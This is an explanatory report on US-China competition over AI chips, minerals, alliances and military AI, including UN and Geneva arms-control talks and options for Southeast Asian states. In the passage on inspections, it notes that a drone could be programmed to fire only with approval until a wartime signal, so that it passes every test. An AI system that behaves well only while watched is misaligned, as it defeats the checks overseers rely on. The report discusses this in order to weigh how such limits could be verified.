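American cloud companies will probably gain. Analysts at Kenanga, a Malaysian investment bank, expect demand to shift to them from operators with Chinese links. Malaysian builders should benefit, since most of their large clients are American, but the country would be less neutral than when both sides were building there. *Behind Malaysia's Data Centre Boom*, a study from Singapore's ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute, says that Malaysia courted these investments without an official policy for the sector, which left it open to unknown risks. One of those risks turned out to be dependence on Chinese customers for American chips.

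### China's controls

China can apply pressure too, because it refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, the metals used in the strong magnets inside cars, drones and missiles. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with Washington, it began requiring licences for exports of seven of them and of the magnets that contain them. Companies in other countries had to apply too. European car-parts makers closed some production lines while they waited, and Suzuki reportedly stopped making its Swift in Japan.

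In October 2025 Beijing went further and announced a rule much like the American one that affected Bosch. Goods made outside China would have needed a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. The next month Beijing suspended this rule for a year as part of a truce with Washington, but kept the licensing requirements from April.

A company can also be caught between the two sets of rules. On 29 September 2025 BIS extended its blacklist to any company that a listed company at least half owns. This would have covered Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips with a blacklisted Chinese owner. The Dutch government took control of Nexperia the next day, citing mismanagement, and China then blocked exports from the company's Chinese plant. Honda soon cut car production in North America for lack of chips, and car workers in Mexico lost shifts. The United States,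 China and the Netherlands all later suspended their measures.

In October 2026 China's commerce ministry published a draft list of 23 AI technologies whose export would need permission, AsiaOne reported. A Chinese company would need a licence to install a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers, but not to let foreigners use it through a website or an app. Technology that is already public would be exempt, so countries could keep downloading China's open-weight models. But if Chinese companies stop publishing their best models, a foreign customer who wants one in its own data centre may need Beijing's permission for the model and Washington's for the chips.

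### Pax Silica and WAICO

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI. ITIF, a Washington think tank, counts seven founding signatories (the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel) and 25 signatories by August 2026 in its *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026). Spain's Elcano Royal Institute also counts the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates among the founders in *Pax Silica*. The European Union signed on 25 June and expects safer supplies and new opportunities for European business, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

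China's counterpart is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). CADE's *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Russia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Laos and Indonesia among them. Vietnam, Brunei, Iran, Togo and Sudan signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

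| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Declaration that signatories join | Organisation with a council and a secretariat in Shanghai |
| Signatories | 25 by August 2026 | At least 34 by the end of July 2026 |
| Southeast Asian signatories include | Singapore, the Philippines | Indonesia, Laos, Vietnam, Brunei |
| What members commit to | Working together on minerals, energy, chips and AI infrastructure | Working together on technical standards and safe AI |
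| What members are offered | Investment, trade and supply-chain projects | Wider access to AI and support for open-source software |

The obligations look light on both sides. The declaration is a political statement rather than a treaty. A separate AI statement, signed by 35 countries, commits them to favour growth over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* describes a council that takes WAICO's decisions and can admit observers. WAICO is meant to harmonise technical standards, according to the RCC, a communications body of mostly former Soviet states. That could matter more than it sounds, because a country that adopts Chinese standards may find Chinese equipment easier to buy later.

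The benefits of joining Pax Silica are still mostly promises. One of the more concrete is "Pax Pass", a planned scheme for members that ship valuable AI goods through Panama, which a US official announced in June, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). Membership has not protected anyone from the chip rule. Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica, needs licences for the same chips as Indonesia, a founder of WAICO. Israel's designers of advanced chips also face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them, according to Holland & Knight.

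Southeast Asian governments feel pressure from both sides. A 2025 trade agreement exempted about three quarters of Malaysia's exports to the United States, including most electronics, from higher tariffs, but left the exemptions open to revision. The US Supreme Court struck down those tariffs in February 2026, and Washington then imposed a temporary 10% tariff and opened a trade review that could lead to more. Malaysia was therefore dealing with the chip rule while its largest export industry depended partly on American goodwill.

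China has pressured the Philippines, which joined Pax Silica in April 2026. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times warned in *Pax Silica only makes the Philippines a sacrificial pawn* (2026) that the country was isolating itself. It cited the Philippines' failure in June to win a UN Security Council seat and said that no other Southeast Asian government had voted for the country. The ballot is secret, so the newspaper has no way to know that.

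### The protests in Manila

The Philippine government agreed to host Pax Silica's first physical project, an industrial hub of 4,000 acres (about 1,600 hectares) at Clark, a former American air base north-west of Manila. Opponents marched in the capital on Independence Day in June and protested outside the US embassy in July. On 31 August several groups launched the Network Opposed to Pax Silica in Quezon City, part of Metro Manila. The largest demonstrations came in November, when President Trump was due in Manila for a regional summit. Thousands of students walked out of classes on 13 November, and thousands of people rallied in the city three days later, according to IBTimes UK's *Thousands Protest in Manila Against US-Led Pax Silica AI Hub*.

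Farmers and Indigenous groups fear losing land, including land near Clark that the Aeta people claim as ancestral. Students in Angeles City, next to the site, said the hub might use a large share of the country's electricity, according to SunStar's *Protesters in CL assail Pax Silica, Trump's Visit* (2026). Many protesters also objected to the nine military sites that American forces can use, because they think the sites could draw the country into a war. Police detained more than 200 people at a separate protest in Muntinlupa, south of the capital. The demonstrations and arrests were large enough to count as upheaval, although people were also protesting against Trump, fuel prices and the war with Iran.

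Tony Oquias, a photographer who started a petition in July, has a more modest request. He told Wang (2026), in *Development should not require Filipinos to surrender sovereignty*, that he doesn't oppose AI or foreign investment but wants independent studies and enforceable safeguards before the government signs a treaty. The interview appeared in Global Times, which has reasons to print such criticism, but the request is sensible. The government has promised hundreds of thousands of jobs. If the hub consisted of data centres with 50 permanent staff each, it would need 2,000 data centres to provide even 100,000 jobs. The promise is plausible only if most of the site goes to factories that employ many people, and it doesn't specify how many jobs would go to the farmers who might have to leave.

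### Who can deal with both sides?

Many governments don't want to choose between the United States and China. Each year the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute asks some 2,000 Southeast Asian officials, academics, business people and journalists which of the two the region should side with if forced to choose. In 2024, 50.5% chose China, and in 2025, 52.3% chose the United States. About 71% of Malaysian respondents chose China that year, and about 86% of Filipino respondents chose the United States. The respondents are professionals, so the results are a poor guide to what farmers near Clark or residents of Johor think.

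Countries in between have benefited from being courted by both powers. In the first nine months of 2026, Malaysia approved about RM60 billion of investment by American companies and about RM38 billion by Chinese companies. Chinese open-weight models also give poorer countries capable AI at little cost. In 2025, shortly before Singapore signed up to Pax Silica, its national AI programme built a version of its Southeast Asian language model on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

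The United Arab Emirates, which has bought Chinese drones and hosts American forces, has bargained best. In July 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) let the Emirati government and approved companies receive advanced chips without a licence. BIS cited the country's support for the war on Iran and its promise to match its AI investments at home with investments in the United States. Other companies in the Emirates still need licences. Few governments could offer as much, and Iranian drones had already hit data centres in the Emirates by then.

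A country can usually deal with both powers if it has something both want and does not depend on either for its defense. Malaysia has land, electricity, a large chip-packaging industry and its own deposits of rare earths. Indonesia has a huge market and no military alliance. Vietnam disputes islands with China but has signed up to WAICO and sells a great deal to the United States. All three have much more freedom to choose in trade, investment and memberships than in advanced chips. American companies design the best chips, so Malaysia's finance officials could only say that the country would comply.

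The Philippines and Taiwan have less freedom to choose between the two powers, because China claims territory that they hold and they rely on American help to keep it. Manila still trades heavily with China, but it cannot easily turn down a project that Washington cares about while its sailors face Chinese ships at Second Thomas Shoal. Laos has the opposite problem because it relies on Beijing to postpone its debts. Countries with little money, electricity or minerals may get no offers from either side. The chip rule has little effect on them for now, but the open-weight models that Chinese companies give away may be very important to them.

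## What limits exist, and what can outside countries do?

No treaty limits how the United States or China may use AI in war. Both must obey the general laws of war, which require attackers to aim only at military targets and take precautions to spare civilians. On AI specifically, the two countries have a short statement about nuclear weapons, an unwritten understanding from November 2026, and rules that each government wrote for itself and can change. Most other countries want more limits and have voted for them at the United Nations by large majorities, but so far they have obtained only two more years of talks.

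### What the presidents agreed

In November 2024, in Lima, President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the firmest limit on military AI that the two countries share, because both governments published it. But it covers only that decision, so software may still search for missile launchers, judge whether a warning is real or draft the options that a president sees. The statement also allows both countries to integrate AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, and Lora Saalman of SIPRI wrote in February 2026 that both showed signs of doing this, according to AsiaOne.

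Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the first two meetings produced a framework for cutting tariffs, a longer trade truce and an agreement to communicate better about AI risks.

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, short for "super intelligence", is the administration's name for AI. He added that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed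 To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails".

Beijing's account is vaguer. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That wording mentions neither military decisions nor an agreement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the understanding.

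Taken literally, the broader of Bessent's two versions would forbid the automatic air-defence mode that US warships have had for decades, so he probably did not mean it. The narrower one would forbid very little, because a president who orders an invasion is a human involved in launching it, even if autonomous weapons do all the killing afterwards. Pentagon policy already required a human to select each target in Iran, but a missile still hit the school in Minab. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that without defined limits on which decisions stay with people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

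Trump has left little room for outside countries to help define those limits. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, while Xi asked for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Afterwards Trump told Fox News that he and Xi would work together on "moderate regulations". They are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

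### The rules each side wrote for itself

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It does not ban autonomous weapons, which it defines as any that pick their own targets once activated. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Human-supervised defences that protect ships and bases against sudden attack are exempt from these reviews, and the deputy defence secretary can waive them in urgent cases.

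"Appropriate" judgment can mean much less than approving each shot. A commander who sends a swarm into an area where only enemy ships should be may already have exercised enough of it. The Pentagon can also change or withdraw a directive whenever it wants, and Emil Michael told senators in May that the rules needed updating. Frudd reports that Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June meant to preserve human accountability and judgment by law, but Congress has passed neither.

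China has taken nearly the opposite approach. In 2018 it told the Geneva talks that it favoured a ban on the use, though not the development, of fully autonomous lethal weapons. It then listed five traits that define them. The table applies these traits to a hypothetical drone that finds and attacks warships by itself but returns when ordered.

| Trait in China's definition | Does the drone have it? |
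|---|---|
| Carries enough force to kill | Yes |
| Operates without human control for its whole mission | Arguably |
| Nobody can stop it once it has started | No |
| Kills regardless of conditions or targets | No |
| Teaches itself abilities beyond what its makers expected | No |

The drone would be an autonomous weapon under the American directive but fall outside China's ban. In 2022 China refined the idea by dividing autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which have these traits, and "acceptable" ones, which do not. Hardly any army would want a weapon that attacks anything and cannot be stopped. Beijing can therefore support a ban while giving up almost nothing the PLA would want, and its support does little for other countries unless the definition changes.

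### Votes in New York

The UN General Assembly has voted on military AI every year since 2023. Its resolutions are not binding, but they show what different countries want. The 2025 figures below come from the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, and the 2024 result comes from earlier UN records. The UN record for 2023 covers the vote in the disarmament committee, which votes before the full Assembly does.

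| Year and subject | For | Against | Abstained | The two rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, autonomous weapons (committee) | 164 | 5 | 8 | China abstained |
| 2024, autonomous weapons | 166 | 3 | 15 | Neither voted against |
| 2025, autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | US against, China abstained |
| 2025, military AI in general | 167 | 5 | 5 | US against |
| 2025, AI in nuclear command systems | 118 | 9 | 44 | US against |

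The majority barely changed in three years, but the United States reversed its position. It supported a resolution on military AI in 2024, according to Klare (2025) in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. In 2025 it joined Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi in opposing a similar one, whose main practical effect was a three-day exchange of views. American diplomats said that trying to settle the future of AI at the UN would be "a gross violation of national sovereignty", according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*.

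The nuclear resolution had much less support, although its central demand resembles what Biden and Xi had agreed. The text, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), calls for human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. This covers the sensors and networks that inform a launch decision as well as the decision itself. Britain and France also voted against the resolution, though in 2022 both had joined the United States in promising to keep humans in charge of nuclear decisions. Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, abstained and said it had weighed AI's opportunities against its risks, according to Transcend Media Service's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems*.

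In October 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reported another large committee majority. The resolution was the clearest instruction yet to the diplomats in Geneva because it called on states to negotiate an instrument.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and lasers designed to blind. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. They decide by consensus, so one country can block what all the others want. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the countries that have exploited this.

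In September 2026 an expert group agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, a first step towards possible treaty talks, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). But American and Russian delegates had spent about 15 hours amending the text and had removed a requirement that a human check targets identified by AI before a strike, RBC-Ukraine reports.

The convention's review conference opened on 16 November. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres asked delegates in a video message for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Russia first blocked the agenda. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed over the next few days. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate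 a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the text offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", which few delegates could explain, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts.

The UN expert group on autonomous weapons has a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years. An earlier draft of the mandate included the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", but these were removed after Russia objected. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

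Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and he blames Washington as well as Moscow. Diplomats told The Guardian, however, that the Americans looked for a compromise while the Russians stalled. Both accounts can be true, since a compromise without obligations suited Washington. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also lists Israel among the opponents of firmer language.

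Several American allies did not want a binding law either. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, citing The Guardian, lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, all of which make weapons with AI. China said it was open to a new protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement". In Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), she also described it as a glass "half full or half empty". The more favorable view seems generous after 12 years of discussion.

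On 23 November Guterres widened his request, calling on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue it. Two days later a UN committee approved a draft on its role in governing non-military AI by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The majority against killer robots evidently does not extend to governing AI in general.

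### The REAIM summits

A third set of talks, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), covers all military AI, including the decision-support systems that the Geneva talks mostly leave aside. The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits in 2023. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action in The Hague that February. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries backed a more specific blueprint, but China declined. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed a list of 20 principles, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

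The commitments were voluntary, so signing required the United States and China to give up very little, but they still stopped signing. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, whose country signed, told Reuters in A Coruña that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", the same trap as in the game of restraint and acceleration.

### Why inspectors would struggle

Limits on autonomous weapons are harder to verify than Cold War limits on missiles. Inspectors could count missiles because they were large and their silos did not move. Two drones can look identical even if only one needs a person's approval to fire, because the difference may be a single setting.

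An inspector could examine a weapon's program and record its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. On a later visit, a matching hash would prove that the program had not changed. But the army would have to show its code to a rival, who could study it for weaknesses. Every update would also change the hash, and Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of their release. Finally, the army could keep a second version elsewhere and install it on the first day of a war.

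Inspectors can test a weapon without reading its code. If a drone fired without approval in 1% of trials, an inspector who ran 300 trials would have a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. But a drone can be programmed to fire only with approval until it receives a wartime signal, and it would then pass all 300 trials.

In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists, suggested checking that a person had approved each attack instead. An army would keep a sealed record of every attack, including evidence of the approval, and publish only the hash. If investigators later asked about a particular strike, the army could open that one record, and they could use the hash to check that nobody had rewritten it. The scheme works after an attack that somebody knows about, so it suits a case like Minab better than a secret weapon. It also can't show whether the person spent 20 seconds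 or an hour on the decision.

### The side that cheats

Many people who accept that AI weapons are dangerous still oppose limits on them because limits would favour the side that cheats, by which they usually mean China. American violations tend to come out, as when anonymous sources told CNN that a chatbot's error had nearly led Americans to board a Chinese ship. China's military is far more secretive.

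In the same game, cheating on a restrained rival is worth 4 − 3*p*, where *p* is the chance of discovery, and restraint is worth 3. If outsiders would discover an American violation 60% of the time, cheating is worth 2.2 to Washington, so it complies. If they would discover a Chinese violation only 20% of the time, cheating is worth 3.4 to Beijing, so it cheats, and the agreement restrains only Washington.

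The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. The United States had given up its own programme in 1969. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet programme only when Soviet scientists began to defect in 1989. Yet the Soviet Union gained no known advantage, because the United States could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons.

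The objection is weaker when there is less to gain from cheating. The invented score of 4 for cheating assumes a large gain, so inspectors would have to catch more than a third of violations to deter it. If the score were only 3.2, a 10% chance of discovery would be enough. The gain from letting software launch nuclear weapons is probably that small or smaller, since few leaders would want to hand over that decision even in secret. The gain from a weapon that finds its own targets under jamming could be large. But much of what has helped Ukraine is terminal guidance, which a ban on autonomous weapons could allow because a pilot picks the target. Countries would then have less to gain from breaking the ban.

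### What the experts proposed in September

Shortly before the Washington summit, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published proposals that grew out of a dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University. The proposals focus on cases where a country would gain little by cheating and an accident could do great damage.

Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or most important infrastructure. She argues that software can malfunction, exceed its orders or fall into someone else's hands, and that the victim may not be able to tell an accident from an attack. Jiang would also ban AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems by itself, and would protect energy, finance and health care. He wants the two governments to define "meaningful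 human control" together because, as China's five traits show, they could easily use the same words for different levels of autonomy.

Jiang also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents, because automated cyberattacks and defences could escalate before anyone understood what had happened. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that hotlines work with Beijing. Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the balloon that crossed the United States in February 2023. She writes that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the leadership has decided how to respond, which may take days.

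A hotline can be useful even if nobody replies. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty in the Mediterranean, Washington used its line to Moscow to explain that the aircraft it was launching were going to help the ship. It needed the Soviet leaders to read the message more than it needed an answer. A Chinese or American officer who knows that a program has done something unintended could send the same kind of warning. Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals when they came out. They would be harder to pursue in Washington than in Beijing, because China's foreign ministry handles AI in its arms-control department, while the American government divides it among several agencies.

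Some rules need no inspectors because each side can see whether the other obeys. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed on how their ships should behave near each other, and any captain could see when a ship broke the rules. The United States and China adopted similar, non-binding rules for ships in 2014 and for aircraft in 2015. Each side could also see whether the other obeyed a rule that uncrewed craft must keep a set distance from crewed warships, whatever software the craft ran.

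Advance notice of tests could also prevent alarm. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other of long-range missile launches at least 24 hours ahead. The United States and China could do the same for large drone trials near each other's forces. Under such an agreement, a trial without notice would itself be informative.

Monitoring compute is the most technically promising method, but perhaps the least useful for military AI. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips and a power supply that satellites and utility records can reveal, and engineers have proposed chips that record the work they do. But Chang Guang trained its model for recognising warships and aircraft on 16 chips, which a system that looks for giant data centres would not detect. Monitoring compute could support an agreement about the most powerful AI systems, but it would reveal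 almost nothing about targeting software.

Several weak checks together can deter cheating. Suppose inspections, compute records and notices of tests each had a 20% chance of exposing a violation, independently of the others. With only one of these checks, a government would do better to cheat. With all three, the chance of discovery is about 49%, and restraint becomes the better choice for a government that thinks its rival is at least 53% likely to show restraint.

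### A treaty without the great powers

Outside countries can write a treaty without waiting for consensus in Geneva. In 1996 the same convention failed to agree on a ban on anti-personnel landmines. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then invited willing governments to write one themselves, and 122 signed it in Ottawa in December 1997, 14 months later. With such timetables in mind, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said in November that states can agree on a treaty in 15 months. She was rejecting an American suggestion, reported by RBC-Ukraine, to spend five years on the mandate alone.

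The landmine treaty worked for years even though the United States, China and Russia never joined it. Recorded casualties from mines and similar devices fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to under 4,000 in 2013, and the legal trade in mines almost stopped. The United States barely used mines after 1991. A ban on cluster munitions followed in 2008, also without those three countries. The last American manufacturer of cluster munitions ended production in 2016 as buyers disappeared, though it had no obligation to stop.

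Both treaties have weakened since Russia invaded Ukraine. Mine casualties have risen again, to around 6,000 in 2024. The United States has sent Ukraine both kinds of weapon. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the landmine treaty because they border Russia or its ally Belarus and want mines for their own defence. For them, the argument about cheats applies equally to a neighbour that never signed. The UN General Assembly still voted 159 to 1 in support of the landmine treaty in December 2025.

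An autonomous weapons treaty would face more obstacles than the landmine ban did. Armies could do without landmines fairly easily, and mines can be found and photographed. Autonomy may matter more in battle, and it leaves no such physical evidence. The countries that have autonomous weapons could also refuse to join, as the nuclear powers have with the treaty banning nuclear weapons. That treaty had 74 parties in October 2025, none of them with nuclear weapons. When its members met this month, 75 states urged the nuclear powers to keep their arsenals under human control, and all nine of those powers stayed away, ETV Bharat reports.

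A treaty among 100 or so willing states would not disarm the Chinese or US military. Its members could still refuse to buy, build or host autonomous weapons that attack people, and they could write a definition stricter than China's before China and the United States agreed on a looser one. If Germany, Japan and South Korea joined, their components would also become unavailable for such weapons, but all three currently oppose binding rules.

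### Conditions on bases and data centres

A host country can refuse a great power's requests, but it risks losing protection. In 1985 New Zealand turned away an American warship because the United States would not say whether it carried nuclear weapons. The next year the United States suspended its security commitment to New Zealand, but New Zealand has kept its policy. New Zealand is far from any likely enemy, while the Philippines is close to China. The Philippine senate voted in 1991 to end the American bases, and the last American forces left in 1992. By early 1995 China had built structures on Mischief Reef, which the Philippines claims. The American departure may not have caused this, but few Filipino officials would want to take that risk again.

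Manila could ask for something narrower, such as a say before American forces launch autonomous weapons from its soil. Its officials already say the sites are for logistics only. Manila could check compliance because launchers are visible, but it could not check whether software in Hawaii had chosen the target. Conditions on hardware are therefore more useful to a host country than conditions on AI.

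Countries that host data centres could try to keep them from becoming targets. Iran said it struck Amazon's site in Bahrain because the American military used it, and outsiders could not tell whether that was true. A host could require operators to declare military customers and to keep their work in separate buildings from the servers that banks use. Malaysia already plans to make its data centres declare chips that fall under American export controls, so it could also ask them about military customers. Even if an enemy did not believe the declarations, it would lose an excuse for an attack.

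### Chips and minerals as leverage

The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan make chips and machines that both rivals need, and Malaysia and Indonesia have minerals. Together they could in theory demand restraint in return for supplies. The closest precedent is the oil embargo that Arab producers imposed on the United States and a few other countries in October 1973 over their support for Israel. The price of oil roughly quadrupled, and Washington worked hard to separate the Israeli and Arab armies. But the producers lifted the embargo in March 1974 without the wider Israeli withdrawal they had demanded, and the importers built stockpiles to limit the harm from any future embargo.

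Chip suppliers would be in a weaker position than the oil producers because most depend on American military protection and their own economies would suffer first if exports stopped. The Dutch learned during the Nexperia dispute how quickly Beijing could respond to a move by one small state. Suppliers could more realistically act together on modest aims, such as a common response to new export rules or a promise not to take each other's customers when one comes under pressure. Southeast Asian governments could start with the chip rule, which hits five countries that now deal with Washington separately.

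### Preparing for the worst

Outside countries can prepare for conflict without anyone else's consent. A week before Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukraine's parliament let the government store its data abroad. Officials copied it to foreign servers, and public services kept running after a missile hit a government data centre. The banks and apps that failed in the Emirates in March could have protected themselves the same way. Laws that require data to stay inside a country hinder this, and governments near Taiwan could relax them now for essential records.

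The International Energy Agency requires its members to hold oil stocks equal to 90 days of net imports. The Philippines had far less than that when the Gulf war began. Chips are harder to store, but hospitals and power companies could keep spare parts for their most important equipment. Evacuation from Taiwan is the hardest to prepare for, so agreements with Taipei on shelter, food and wages would probably save more foreign workers than ships would. These measures would also be useful in an earthquake, which makes them easier to justify to taxpayers than measures that depend on what Washington and Beijing agree to.
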